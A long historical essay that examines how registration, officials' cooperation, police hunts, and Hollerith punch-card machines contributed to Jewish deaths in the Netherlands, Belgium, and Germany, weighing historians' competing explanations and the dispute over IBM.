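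Historians describe his motives differently. Loe de Jong, who wrote the official Dutch history of the war, called him a perfect example of an officious bureaucrat. Bob Moore considered him dangerous because of his unshakeable belief in hierarchy and his devotion to authority. Seltzer and Anderson instead emphasise opportunism and zeal for his profession. These explanations can overlap, since an official may improve a register both out of devotion to his superiors and out of zeal for his work.

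Seltzer and Anderson's finding is based on six men. Besides Lentz, they are J. C. Capt and Calvert Dedrick of the United States Census Bureau, René Carmille in France, Gunnar Jahn in Norway and Richard Korherr, Heinrich Himmler's statistician. Three headed national statistical agencies, and the others were respected senior specialists. The harm associated with their actions varied greatly, and some proposed new data collection rather than helping to deport anyone.

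All six came to Seltzer and Anderson's attention because of misuse or attempted misuse of population data. Many harmless officials are zealous too, so without a comparison group of statisticians who declined to help, the study cannot establish how much zeal increased the risk. It also leaves the role of obedience uncertain, because Seltzer and Anderson list "obedience or fear" as a single possible motive and conclude only that fear seemed less decisive. The study covers senior men with room for initiative, not the clerks who copied their lists.

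### The Jewish Council

The Jewish Council also produced lists and supplied typists, but its position differed from that of the officials because its two presidents, Abraham Asscher and David Cohen, and its staff belonged to the group that the Germans were persecuting. The Germans had it formed in 1941 to carry out their regulations among the Jewish population. Council members who resigned still had a "J" on their identity cards and still faced persecution, while an official who resigned lost his post.

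In May 1943 the Germans demanded that the Council name people for deportation, and the presidents complied against their will. Presser noted bitterly that the presidents' own names were not among the 7,000 on the list. De Jong pointed out that only about 500 of those called up obeyed. The Low Countries' *The Holocaust in Dutch Historiography* compares these two historians with a third, Abel Herzberg, who like them was a Jewish survivor.

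Herzberg defended the Jewish Council, arguing that when it began there was some reason to think it might prevent something worse. Presser called its conduct collaboration. De Jong considered it a German tool from the start but thought it unjust to blame only the presidents. He thought the Council could have given the Germans minimal help while secretly arranging for as many Jews as possible to hide. This would have required its leaders to take great risks with other people's lives as well as their own. Hannah Arendt's criticism of Jewish councils is part of the same dispute.

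### The reckoning after the war

In 1947 the Dutch authorities prosecuted Asscher and Cohen. But according to Bakker, no Dutch official was ever punished for helping with the anti-Jewish measures, except for a group of violent policemen who had hunted Jews in hiding and exceeded their authority.

The post-war purge opened about 30,000 files on public employees, and the government had dismissed 10,558 officials by April 1946. But the investigators did not consider the Aryan declaration, the registration of Jews or the ordinary arrests. Lentz received three years in prison for his work on labour conscription and on a new ration card designed to cut the resistance off from food and other necessities. The judgment did not mention the registration.

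Frederiks lost his post for weakening resistance to the Germans, but his discharge was honourable because the ruling found that he had been loyal and had prevented much suffering by staying in office. R. A. Verwey, the secretary-general for Social Affairs, was penalised for helping to send Dutch workers to Germany, but not for sending almost 8,000 Jews to labour camps in the Netherlands. In the purge, officials were judged mainly by the harm they had done to the resistance and to non-Jewish Dutch people, and by that standard many could truthfully say they had served the population.

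Bakker argues that the whole administration, led by the secretaries-general, sacrificed the Jews step by step to preserve itself, and treated its own survival as the national interest. He rejects the idea that the persecution depended on a few bad officials. His account explains why the officials could regard each concession as responsible. It explains less well why clerks corrected forms so diligently or why Lentz wanted control of every "J", since neither was obviously necessary to keep the administration running.

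In January 2020, the Dutch government apologised for the authorities' role in the persecution of Jews. Amsterdam apologised on 24 April 2025, after NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies, investigated its municipal services. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam mayor to apologise for city's role in WWII* (2025) reported that the city would set aside 25 million euros to strengthen the Jewish community. Mayor Femke Halsema spoke at the Hollandsche Schouwburg, a theatre where the Germans had assembled Jews for deportation. She said that the city government had been "not heroic, not determined and not merciful", according to Religion News Service's *Amsterdam mayor apologizes for the city's role in the Holocaust* (2025). TracesOfWar's *Burgemeester Halsema biedt excuses aan voor rol Amsterdam bij Jodenvervolging* quotes her as saying that officials had been cold and formalistic,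 and even willing to cooperate. JNS's *Jewish orgs welcome mayor's apology for Amsterdam's role in WWII persecution* reported that the two main Jewish organisations welcomed the apology.

Local research is continuing. *Jewish Rotterdam* (NIOD, 2026), a history by Marleen van den Berg that the city commissioned, covers the Jewish community's loss of rights, its persecution and the return of survivors. Researchers in Amsterdam's archives found that officials had strictly followed German orders, but a NIOD researcher warned that such documents make it hard to judge how much resistance there was (NL Times, *Amsterdam officials followed Nazi orders but to what extent is unclear*). For example, a policeman who warned a family and then reported that nobody was at home would appear in the files to have followed his orders.

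## How much registration and obedience explain Dutch and Belgian deaths

Administrative files may not record that a policeman warned a family, but historians can still count how many of a town's Jewish residents were alive in 1945. They have therefore compared survival rates, first between countries and later between towns. In 1996 the social historians Wout Ultee and Henk Flap called the combination of weak antisemitism and a high death rate the "Dutch paradox". Bakker (2020), in *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust*, points out that the Germans ran the Netherlands with fewer than 2,000 administrative staff of their own. They needed Dutch help, but that doesn't mean Dutch help explains why the death rate was so much higher than in Belgium.

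### The rival explanations

Blom looked for causes among the persecutors, the victims and the society around them. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi party were strong, and four out of five of its leading men were Austrian Nazis. Belgium and France had military administrations, and the army's reluctance to take part delayed the persecution there. The Netherlands also had little forest to hide in, and it bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Blom thought the Dutch deferred to authority until early 1943, when the defeat at Stalingrad made Germany look less likely to win the war. But he gave most weight to the efficient bureaucracy and its registers. He thought registration was less efficient in Belgium and France because people there had a tradition of evading their governments.

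Moore largely agreed, and he argued that deference also influenced the Jews themselves. He wrote that most never tried to hide, partly because they respected authority. Many also had parents or children to look after, or lacked money or a safe place to hide.

Griffioen and Zeller instead emphasised how the Germans organised the deportations. In the Netherlands, the Germans relied on deception and intimidation and granted temporary exemptions, which gave people a reason to seek a legal delay rather than hide. In Belgium, they used so much force at the start that they fooled few people. Jewish organisations there built on pre-war networks, non-Jews helped, and large numbers of Jews were in hiding by September and October 1942. On this account, equally good registers could lead to very different death rates, depending on how the police used them. According to Tammes, Griffioen and Zeller's 2008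 dissertation compares the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 35 characteristics, and they still count registration and the card index of Jews among the important ones.

Croes doubts that exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam, since more than 93 percent of the Jewish Council's exempted staff and their families lived in the city in April 1943. But his figures for November 1942 show 12,800 exemptions of all kinds outside the city and 28,800 in it. That is about one for every five Jews who lived outside Amsterdam in 1941 and one for every three who lived there, so the hope of an exemption could have influenced decisions in both places.

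### Survival by municipality

Croes and Tammes tested these explanations against differences within the Netherlands. They could use surviving lists from 306 of the 496 municipalities that had Jewish inhabitants in October 1941. They checked the 126,619 names on these lists against *In Memoriam*, a memorial book of Jews who died in the persecution.

A computer searched the book for each person by date of birth and the first two letters of their first name and surname. It counted those it found as dead and everyone else as survivors, so one wrong digit in a birth date could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor. The overall survival rate was 29.6 percent, compared with the 27.1 percent that the historian Gerhard Hirschfeld had calculated. The average error was therefore small, although it could have been larger in individual towns.

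| Municipality | Jews on the list | Survival rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Winschoten | 430 | 12.1 |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 23.6 |
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25.3 |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35.4 |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 45.9 |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52.1 |
| Blaricum | 120 | 68.1 |

Among the larger communities, Jews in Enschede were twice as likely to survive as Jews in Amsterdam. Among municipalities with at least 100 Jews, Winschoten had the lowest survival rate and Blaricum had the highest.

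Croes and Tammes then looked for patterns in the 47 municipalities of that size. They left out smaller places, where the fate of one family could produce a rate of zero or 100 percent. They used multilevel analysis, which jointly estimates the effects of a person's characteristics, the municipality and the police district. This reduces the risk of mistaking a difference between residents for a difference between towns.

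Survival was lower where more local policemen were pro-German, as judged by how many lost their jobs after the war because of their conduct. It was also lower where Protestants and Catholics seldom married each other, a sign of a more divided society. Survival was higher where more of the population was Catholic, and where more Jews had converted to Christianity, probably because converts could put other Jews in touch with non-Jews willing to help. Contrary to expectation, survival was lower where deportations began later, and Croes has no ready explanation.

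Jewish residents' survival was no lower in municipalities with a pro-German burgomaster than in the rest. This fits the fact that burgomasters of both kinds supplied lists. The finding offers little support, at least with regard to Jewish residents, for the common argument that staying in office kept out somebody worse. The comparison cannot show what would have happened if burgomasters had refused to supply lists, because nearly all of them complied.

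### Obedience measured by votes

Croes and Tammes tested whether deference to authority led to more deaths, using votes to measure deference in each municipality. Dutch clergy told their congregations which party to vote for, so the researchers compared religious affiliation in the 1930 census with votes in the 1939 election. They divided the percentage of Catholics in a municipality by the percentage of votes for the Catholic party. A town that was 60 percent Catholic and gave the party 60 percent of its votes would score 1. If the party got only 40 percent, the town would score 1.5 and count as less obedient. Croes and Tammes made the same calculation for Protestants and for all Christians together.

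If Blom and Moore were right, more obedient towns should have had fewer survivors. Neither the Catholic nor the Protestant measure of obedience was related to survival. But by the measure for all Christians, more obedient towns had more survivors. Croes suggests that more obedient Christians may also have been more inclined to help the persecuted. His conclusion describes obedience and survival as uncorrelated, which understates the positive relationship he found for all Christians.

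That possibility reveals the measure's weakness. Someone who votes as a priest advises shows loyalty to the church, and the same loyalty could lead him to shelter a family if the priest asks. His vote doesn't indicate whether he would obey a German order. The measure also describes voters, while Blom's argument is largely about officials, whose compliance with registration hardly varied from town to town. The result therefore counts against a general link between a deferential population and Jewish deaths, but it does little to weaken the argument about officials. Croes replies to such criticism that Blom and Moore did not measure obedience at all.

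He and Tammes used election results to test another of Blom's suggestions, that weak antisemitism had given Dutch Jews a false sense of security. If so, survival should have been higher where the Dutch Nazi party did well in 1939, but they found no relationship.

### Registration within and between countries

A good register in every Dutch municipality could have lowered Jewish survival throughout the country, while other factors produced the differences between places such as Enschede and Amsterdam. Croes argues that registration cannot have doomed the Jews, because municipalities registered them in the same way and yet Jewish survival rates differed greatly between municipalities. He is right that registration did not settle anyone's fate. But his conclusion also counts the almost complete registration among the common explanations of the low national survival rate that "cannot be true",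 which doesn't follow. If all the houses in one town are wooden and all those in another are brick, wood cannot explain which houses in the first town burned down, but it may well explain why that town lost more houses than the other.

The same reasoning applies to officials' obedience. To test whether registration or obedience mattered nationally, one has to compare the Netherlands with countries where that factor was weaker or absent. Belgium is a less obvious contrast than Blom implied. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, the Germans supervised the administration of the Netherlands, Belgium and France but left daily work to local officials wherever possible. Tammes describes how all Belgian municipalities cooperated in registering Jews. They kept a separate card register of Jews and passed changes of address to the Security Police. In the summer of 1941 they had to stamp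 Jews' identity cards "Juif-Jood".

Belgium also had a register of Jews and a stamped identity card, yet 60 percent of its Jews survived, so the existence of a register cannot explain the difference in death rates between Belgium and the Netherlands. The quality of the records still might, particularly the quality of the Dutch identity card and the registries behind it, but nobody has measured how much this added to the Dutch death toll.

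In a wider comparison in 2009, Tammes sorted 21 occupied or allied countries and territories into those that registered Jews before deporting or killing them, those that did so only partly or later, and those that did not register them. Apart from Denmark, the places without registration had among the highest shares killed, between 90 and 100 percent, though they should have had the lowest if registration was essential. Where registration came first, the share killed ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in the Greek town of Kavala. In the line Tammes fitted to the data, the share killed rose by 10.6 percentage points with each step towards less registration, but the slope was not statistically significant.

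In much of eastern Europe, German killing units and local collaborators shot people near their homes or drove them into ghettos without listing them first. This is strong evidence against the claim that persecutors need a register. The evidence is much weaker for north-western Europe, where Denmark was the only country without a registration of Jews. In the late summer of 1943 the Germans raided the Jewish community's offices there for names and addresses but found little, because its leaders had moved the records to public archives. About 7,200 of some 8,000 Jews then escaped to Sweden by boat. The missing lists probably helped, but so did a leaked warning and the nearness of neutral Sweden, and we cannot separate these causes using one case.

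Tammes also found no significant effect of registration when comparing Dutch municipalities, but registration differed so little between them that the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect.

### Refugees and avoiding registration

Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. If so, registration made people more likely to die, even compared with others living in the same country under the same police.

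Croes and Tammes found no difference in survival nationally between Jews of Dutch and German nationality. Jews of other nationalities survived more often than Dutch Jews, and in Amsterdam German Jews did too. In *Surviving the Holocaust*, Tammes (2017) traced more than 76,000 people from a May 1941 registration list in Amsterdam and found that between 24.7 and 25.7 percent survived. In his model, Dutch-born women aged 15 to 30 who had no job and belonged to the main Jewish congregation had a 24.4 percent chance of survival, compared with 33.8 percent for otherwise similar women born abroad.

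Everyone in that comparison was on the registration list, so avoiding registration cannot explain why the immigrants survived more often. Some refugees may have stayed off the lists and lived, but few are known to have done so, and these survival rates would not include them.

Tammes suggests instead that immigrants better understood what the Nazis intended and were quicker to hide or flee. German Jews also held posts in the Jewish Council and at Westerbork, which helped them delay deportation for themselves and their relatives. But neither advantage was reliable. A study by Herman van Rens, which Tammes cites, found that in the southern province of Limburg, German Jews had the lowest survival rate of any nationality and Polish Jews the highest.

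Other differences in survival among the people on the Amsterdam list were larger. The Germans exempted Jews married to non-Jews from deportation for a time, and their estimated chance of survival was 63.3 percent, with other characteristics held constant. It was 48.9 percent for those who had left Judaism and 13 percent for unskilled workers. The authorities had addresses for all of these people, so survival evidently also depended on legal status, money and non-Jewish friends.

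### The hunt for people in hiding

Croes thinks a better explanation is how ferociously the Security Police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and that the hunters caught at least 12,000, more than Moore had thought. About 16,100 survived in hiding. In Belgium about 30,000 hid after the violent raids of September and October 1942, and the police caught at most 8,240.

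The Dutch figures are probably too low because the police often failed to report people they had caught in hiding as punishment cases, the label the Westerbork camp used for them. The Rotterdam police arrested at least 897 people in hiding, but the camp registered only 285 punishment cases from the city. In Amsterdam, the Dutch police arrested about 6,000 Jews, and the Henneicke Column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties, caught about 8,370. The camp registered 5,094 punishment cases from Amsterdam. Nobody knows how many of the other people caught there had been in hiding.

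By Croes's minimum figures, the hunters caught about 43 percent of those in hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 27 percent in Belgium. This difference accounts for only a small part of the 33-point gap in survival rates between the countries. If the Dutch capture rate had been 27 percent, about 4,300 more people would have survived, raising the national survival rate from 27 to about 30 percent. Even if the hunters caught twice as many people as Croes's minimum, the same calculation adds only about nine percentage points.

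A larger part of the difference comes from how many people hid. About 45 percent of Jews in Belgium went into hiding, compared with about 20 percent in the Netherlands. If 45 percent had hidden in the Netherlands and the hunters had still caught 43 percent of them, about 20,000 more people would have lived, or nearly 15 percent of the country's Jews. Both calculations are rough, and the causes overlap, since a severe hunt also discourages people from hiding. But they suggest that Griffioen and Zeller's question, why so many more Jews in Belgium went into hiding in time, matters more than Croes's.

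The intensity of the police hunt for Jews helps explain differences in survival within the Netherlands. From April 1943 until the liberation, the Security Police in Maastricht, who covered Limburg, recorded 52 arrests of Jews. Relative to the size of the Jewish population, the Amsterdam office made ten times as many. In the province of Utrecht, where 51 percent of Jews survived, the Security Police left most of the hunt to Dutch detectives until 1944. These detectives were loosely supervised and let many people go, sometimes for money.

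Survival was lower in districts where the police office was moderately active than in those where it was most active. Croes suggests that the police may have tried hardest where the ordinary deportations had gone badly. This is difficult to test because the country had only seven districts. In Overijssel, survival was lower in municipalities with more resistance, perhaps because the Security Police concentrated on resistance networks and found hidden Jews in the process.

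Registration may also have helped the hunters, because the stamped identity card and the central registry made it riskier for Jews in hiding to leave their hiding places. If so, the hunters' success was partly due to the records, which Croes wants to rule out as an explanation.

### Brussels and Antwerp

Survival differed as sharply within Belgium. The historian Lieven Saerens calculated survival rates of 65 percent in Liège, 63 percent in Brussels, 58 percent in Charleroi and 35 percent in Antwerp. The 28-percentage-point gap between Brussels and Antwerp is almost as large as the gap between Belgium and the Netherlands, and Antwerp's rate was about the same as The Hague's.

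Tammes reports that Brussels and Antwerp both built the register of Jews conscientiously. Brussels took on twenty extra staff, made two copies of each card and noted the registration on identity cards and on birth, marriage and death records. Antwerp took on forty and transferred changes from the population register to the cards every day. Saerens thinks Antwerp's death rate was higher partly because the city had registered foreign Jews earlier and, in June 1942, recorded more accurately who had collected the compulsory yellow star.

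Antwerp's police were also less reluctant than the Brussels police to help round up Jews, according to the historians Majerus and Rousseaux. This is better evidence about officials' cooperation than the Dutch municipal study provides, because it compares how willingly two forces helped under the same German military administration.

But most of Antwerp's Jews lived in one district beside the central station, which must have made round-ups easier for the police. Many were immigrants, with Poles the largest group, and Yiddish was widely spoken, so fewer people may have had non-Jewish friends to turn to. Immigrants were over-represented among those deported from Antwerp, whereas in Amsterdam they were under-represented. A comparison of just two cities, Antwerp and Brussels, cannot determine how many of Antwerp's additional deaths were due to the police and how many to the more accurate records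 or the concentration of Jews near the station. It does show that a complete register and a German order were not enough to produce a death rate like Antwerp's, since Brussels had both and a lower death rate.

### Limburg and Groningen

Later regional research found larger differences within the Netherlands than were previously known. In Limburg, the police caught about 10 percent of the Jews in hiding, roughly a third of the rate in Amsterdam, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). About 2,200 Dutch and German Jews survived in the province. Croes and Tammes's lists for Limburg contain only 1,441 people, so many of the survivors must have come from elsewhere. The population register would have led the police to the homes they had left. This also makes the municipal study harder to interpret, because it counts people where they were registered,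 even if their survival depended on what happened where they hid.

Groningen, in the north-east, had the opposite outcome. The historian Richard Paping and his colleagues traced every Jewish resident of five present-day municipalities there individually, which avoids much of the error in computer matching. The University of Groningen's *More Jewish residents of five Groningen municipalities killed than previously estimated* (2023) reports that 111 of the 1,142 Jewish residents living there in mid-1942 survived, or 9.7 percent, compared with an earlier estimate of 15 percent. About a fifth of the survivors had non-Jewish spouses.

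Paping's tentative explanation is the order in which the Germans deported people. In July 1942 they took younger heads of households, supposedly to work, and a third of these men were dead by October. Their families stayed behind, in effect as hostages for the men's safety, and few of them hid. From early November the Germans deported the families too. This explanation resembles Griffioen and Zeller's account of deception, and the same kind of municipal list was in use as in Enschede. The explanation is harder to reconcile with Croes and Tammes's finding that survival was lower where deportations began later. The Security Police office for Groningen was also the most violent in the country, and survival in its district was significantly lower than in districts with moderately violent offices, so the hostage effect may be only part of the reason.

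## German censuses, punch cards and the dispute over IBM

Dutch clerks copied the addresses for the summonses by hand, and the Inspectorate used its punch-card machine mainly to count people. Historians disagree about how much such machines mattered in Germany. In 1984 the German researchers Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth argued that Nazi censuses and punch cards prepared the way for mass murder. In 2001 the American journalist Edwin Black accused IBM, whose German subsidiary supplied the machines, of helping to automate the killing. Both arguments depend on what the machines could do with a census form.

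### How punch-card tabulation works

American clerks counted every census from 1790 to 1880 by hand, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *How Technology Is Making it Possible to Build the Largest Dataset* (2023). The forms grew longer and the population larger, and tabulating the 1880 census took eight years, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked for the census, invented a machine to speed up the work, and the census office used it in 1890.

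Before a machine could count answers, clerks had to turn them into numbers. A 1933 photograph from the German census office, reproduced by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, shows women working near a board with coding instructions. The code for Jews was 3. An operator then punched a hole in a stiff card, in the column for the question and at the position for the number. In 1890 the operator pushed a stylus into a hole in a celluloid panel, and the device punched the matching spot on a card at the back.

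A reading machine pressed pins against each card. Where there was a hole, a pin passed through and closed an electrical circuit, which advanced a counter by one. The Conversation's *How the US census kickstarted America's computing industry* gives the example of a white male farmer, whose card advanced a counter for each of those three categories. A sorting machine dropped each card into a pile according to the number punched in one chosen column. The cards were sturdy enough to go through the machines many times, so staff could reuse them for other tables.

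Suppose a town has twelve residents in three districts, and the census office wants to know how many people of each religion live in each district. Column 1 of every card gives the district and column 2 the religion, with 1 for Protestant, 2 for Catholic and 3 for Jewish. The operator sorts the cards on column 1, which produces piles of four, five and three. She runs the first pile through the counting machine with its counters connected to column 2, and they stop at 3, 1 and 0. She writes down that row, which later machines could print, resets the counters and runs the next pile. After the last pile she has this table:

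| District | Protestant | Catholic | Jewish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Twelve forms would be quicker to sort by hand than with punch-card machines, but a national census has millions. In 1890 the American authorities certified the population of every state before the end of November. The eight years spent on the 1880 census are not a fair comparison, because they covered the full tabulations, while state totals require only one simple count. The machines were most useful for tables that combined several questions, since clerks working from paper forms had to go through them again for each new combination.

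The table for the invented town shows that there are three Jews in district 2, but not who they are. To find them, the operator could sort that district's cards on column 2 and take out the three with a hole at 3. The machine does this quickly, but the cards contain only codes. If one of the codes is the number of the original form, a clerk can fetch the form and copy the name and address. An office could also punch names into the cards letter by letter, but this takes many more columns. Both methods work only if somebody recorded the names, and the addresses are those of census day.

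### The censuses of 1933 and 1939

The Nazi government held its first census in 1933, within months of taking power, and Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, took on the processing. The census counted Jews by religion, as German population records traditionally did, so it did not count Jews who had converted to Christianity as Jewish.

The government planned the next census for 1938 but postponed it to 17 May 1939, by which time Germany had annexed Austria and the Sudetenland. According to Tracing the Past, which publishes an online database drawn from this census, the head of each household had to fill in a supplementary card on descent, stating whether each resident's four grandparents were Jewish. Residents who wanted to keep their answers from the head of the household could fill in their own card and give it to him in a sealed envelope, which he had to pass unopened to the census enumerator.

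Officials used the answers to publish tables of Jews and people of partly Jewish descent by region and by size of municipality. They counted anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew.

The supplementary cards were paper records of named people, separate from the punch cards, and the authorities kept many of them after the count. By 1942, officials had collected the cards of every household where somebody had a Jewish grandparent and sent them to the Reich Genealogy Office, which occupied a building seized from Berlin's Jewish community. The surviving set is about 87 percent complete. Tracing the Past says its database lets users search by street address for around two-thirds of the roughly 170,000 Holocaust victims from Germany.

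If researchers can find people this way now, the police could in principle have done so then, without any machine. Whether the police did so is a separate question from whether anyone was found through the punch cards. The two questions are easy to confuse because both sets of cards came from the same census.

### How the police got names in Germany

Kater's *Order as a Premise for Destruction* summarises Aly and Roth's *Die restlose Erfassung* (roughly, "registration without remainder"). According to Kater's summary, the SS wanted a file of Jews that would include converts as well as members of congregations, and separate counts of German and foreign Jews. Punch cards and passports helped the authorities round up Jews with Polish citizenship shortly before the war and leave them in the no-man's-land on the Polish border. Officials at the Wannsee Conference planned with specific information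 about German Jews and educated guesses about most others.

Kater finds this convincing and concludes that order by punch card prepared the path to Auschwitz. But much of the evidence he relays is about planning, which can be done with counts alone. The round-up of Polish Jews comes closer to showing that the cards helped find individuals, but passports also recorded citizenship, and Kater does not separate the role of the cards from that of the passports in his summary.

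The historian Saul Friedländer accepts part of the argument in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* He has no doubt that the authorities used the Hollerith system to identify Jews by ancestry in Germany and the territories it annexed, and he thinks the resulting lists were "probably the basis" for the deportations from these areas.

In an article subtitled "the nonrole of punched card technology and census work", Friedrich Kistermann (1997) examined the German censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 to counter the view that the authorities used census results in the Holocaust. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum likewise maintains that the Germans located their victims with paper records and local knowledge. The records included Jewish communities' membership records, parish records of converts, tax records and police registries of Jews. Neighbours also pointed people out, and many Jews identified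 themselves when ordered to because they feared what would happen if they refused.

The police also had the residents' registration, which required Germans to register with the local authorities and report every move. According to Aly and Roth, this duty became universal only in the first years of Nazi rule. Identity papers made Jews easier to recognise. From August 1938 the government required Jews without a recognisably Jewish first name to add "Israel" or "Sara", and from October it had a "J" stamped on all new passports issued to Jews.

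Systematic deportations from Germany began in October 1941. By then the addresses in the census were 29 months old, while the residents' registration was supposed to contain current ones. The supplementary cards would have been more useful for checking a person's grandparents, especially if the person was a convert and therefore missing from congregations' membership records. The deportation lists therefore probably didn't depend mainly on the census, but officials could still have taken names from the supplementary cards and looked up the current addresses elsewhere.

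The authorities certainly compiled one large file by hand, the *Volkstumskartei*, which was the Security Police's index of the Reich's non-German inhabitants. *IBM and the Holocaust* (Ginsburg, 2006), an essay written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes the historian Michael Allen's description of it from his review of Black's book. Officials compared the national card file with police files of Jewish identity cards, and statisticians attached black tabs to the cards of Jews. This is almost the same method as in the Netherlands. Allen's example shows that the German police could build such an index without Hollerith cards, but it doesn't establish how they made other lists.

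### The statisticians

Kater considers the machines the less important part of Aly and Roth's story. He was more struck by how many of the people who ran them were not SS men and how well their careers went after the war.

Friedrich Burgdörfer, who became head of Bavaria's statistical office in 1939, was especially keen for that year's census to register all Jews in Germany and Austria, including people of partly Jewish descent. In 1940 he wrote an expert assessment of a plan to resettle more than six million Jews in Madagascar and approved the plan in principle. He lost his professorship after the war but got it back in 1949.

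The medical statistician Siegfried Koller and the racial hygienist Heinrich Wilhelm Kranz published a plan for identifying and neutralising "asocial" Germans, and did not rule out killing them. According to Aly and Roth, the plan would have affected 1.6 million people, but the government never carried it out because the army needed Koller's expertise during the Russian campaign. After seven years in a Soviet-controlled prison, Koller joined West Germany's federal statistical office in 1953 and later became a professor at Mainz.

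These men shared Lentz's professional zeal, but Koller had also joined the Nazi party in 1933 and Burgdörfer worked with its racial policy office. Their initiative in proposing new categories and counts mattered more to the planning than a faster machine would have.

The history also affected later censuses. In 1983, public protest stopped a planned West German census. People protested partly because they feared how computers would be used to process their answers. The website for Germany's 2011 census carried an article on population statistics under the Nazis, Jutta Wietog's *Bevölkerungsstatistik im Dritten Reich* (2001).

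### Black's case against IBM

Dehomag began in 1910, when Willy Heidinger, a German who sold adding machines, licensed Hollerith's technology. Hollerith's company later became part of IBM. In 1922 Thomas J. Watson, who ran IBM, made a deal that gave it 90 percent of Dehomag, according to Significance, a statistics magazine.

Black argues that IBM knowingly provided its technology to the Nazis from 1933 until the end of the war. On the website for his book, IBM and the Holocaust, he stresses that Dehomag leased its machines rather than selling them, designed custom systems for its customers and was their only source of punch cards. IBM therefore had a continuing relationship with the German authorities, and had staff who knew what a customer wanted to count.

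Several of Black's critics accept much of this business history. The historian David Cesarani, writing in Times Higher Education, praised Black's account of how Watson disguised profits to avoid German tax. Cesarani also found "shocking evidence" that IBM in America kept supplying cards and services to customers in Nazi Europe during the war. Watson accepted a medal from Hitler in 1937 and returned it only in June 1940.

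Friedländer is less sure how far New York controlled the subsidiaries once the war had spread. In October 1941 Watson told them to make their own decisions and not to ask headquarters for help. Black treats this as a pretence and describes untraceable deals through IBM's Geneva office. Friedländer points out that Black relies on two newspaper articles, from 1945 and 1946, for this central argument.

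Cesarani and other reviewers also accused Black of judging Watson by what people learned later. In the *New York Times* review *'I.B.M. and the Holocaust'*, Bernstein (2001) argued that even many Jews did not realise until 1942 at the earliest that the Nazis were determined to commit genocide. This is a fair objection to calling IBM a partner in genocide from 1933, but a weaker defence of doing business with a government that was already persecuting Jews openly. Cesarani and Bernstein both still condemn Watson's conduct.

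Black's claim about the machines themselves is harder to defend. He calls IBM's help "indispensable" to what he describes as the automation of human destruction. Yet he writes in his introduction that "the Holocaust would still have occurred without IBM", and that it often did proceed with bullets, death marches and paper records. Gabriel Schoenfeld, another reviewer whom Ginsburg quotes, asked how the machines could then have been indispensable.

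Black could reply that he means the speed and scale of the killing. His website claims that Hitler reached the "staggering numbers" only with IBM's technology. But according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, about 4.5 million of the six million Jews killed lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, many of them in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find. Even if all the other deaths had depended on punch cards, which nobody has shown, they would make up about a quarter of the total.

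Some reviewers were more favourable. The Christian Science Monitor's *An eager vendor in deadly computations* called the research careful and said Black had convincingly shown that punch cards were central to the operation of the Third Reich. But in a review titled *Corporate Guilt Exaggerated*, the historian Harold James found the accusations largely unconvincing.

Black says on his website that several of his reviewers made false or misleading statements and retracted them when challenged. In a letter that appears online as American Heritage's *Holocaust Revisionism?* (2024), he disputed two claims in a 2001 review by Frederick E. Allen (not the historian quoted above). Allen wrote that punch-card machines were so scarce that the SS Race and Settlement Office had none until 1943. Black replied that this office screened SS officers' marriages and adoptions, so the date it got a machine is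 not evidence about the camps. Allen also wrote that IBM had shared everything it knew about Germany's punch cards with the Allies, which Black called a fabrication. Even if Black is right on both points, that does not establish that the machines were used to find people.

### Running the camps, counting Jews and finding them

There is strong evidence that punch-card machines helped the German state to function. Cesarani writes that the army used them extensively and that they helped to run the railways and the concentration camps. In 1942 the headquarters of the camp system began using them to keep track of living prisoners, especially their occupations. If a camp needed tailors, the SS could locate some elsewhere in the system and move them. The machines therefore helped the SS to exploit prisoners, even though they did not select people for arrest. Black's broader claims, such as that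 the Germans tracked every bullet on punch cards, are hard to take literally.

The machines also counted Jews, which even Black's harshest critics do not deny, and the German censuses were designed partly for that purpose. On 28 October 1939 the Germans took a census of the Jews in Warsaw and had the results within two days, probably, Friedländer thinks, because they used Hollerith machines. The administration used the information to limit food supplies and mobilise forced labour. If he is right, the machines contributed to persecution in at least one city in eastern Europe.

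The Warsaw census was much less useful for finding people. When the deportations began in July 1942, the Jewish police had to bring about 6,000 people a day to the assembly square, and in Friedländer's view they did not need machine-made lists to do it. In most of Poland, the Baltic countries and the occupied Soviet territories, Jews reported to a given place at a given time because the Germans ordered them to.

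Cesarani rejects the idea that the machines located victims, arguing that they "did not identify Jews" but only processed faster what people had already collected. This is correct but slightly understates the effect of speed, because picking one group out of millions of records was slow by hand and a sorting machine could shorten that step considerably. However, the German police already had separate files on Jews, and the 1939 census had put the answers about grandparents on separate cards, so there was less need for a machine to pick the group out.

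Machine-sorted census data may have contributed to some deportation lists in Germany and the annexed territories, as Friedländer believes, but the documented paper files make it doubtful that those lists depended on the machines. Friedländer considers the link much harder to demonstrate for most other countries. Black relies on the contrast between the Netherlands and France, where the authorities did not process the registration of Jews by machine. Friedländer objects that the SS and the French police still obtained the names and addresses of foreign Jews in France without machine-made lists.

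## The Paris police card index and the statistician René Carmille

The Paris police built a card index of Jews on paper and used it to find foreign Jews, without machine-made lists. After the armistice of June 1940, the Germans occupied northern and western France, including Paris, while Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy controlled the south. French officials continued to administer both zones. A new statistical service in Lyon, under René Carmille, had punch-card machines and a plan to number the whole population.

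### The Tulard index

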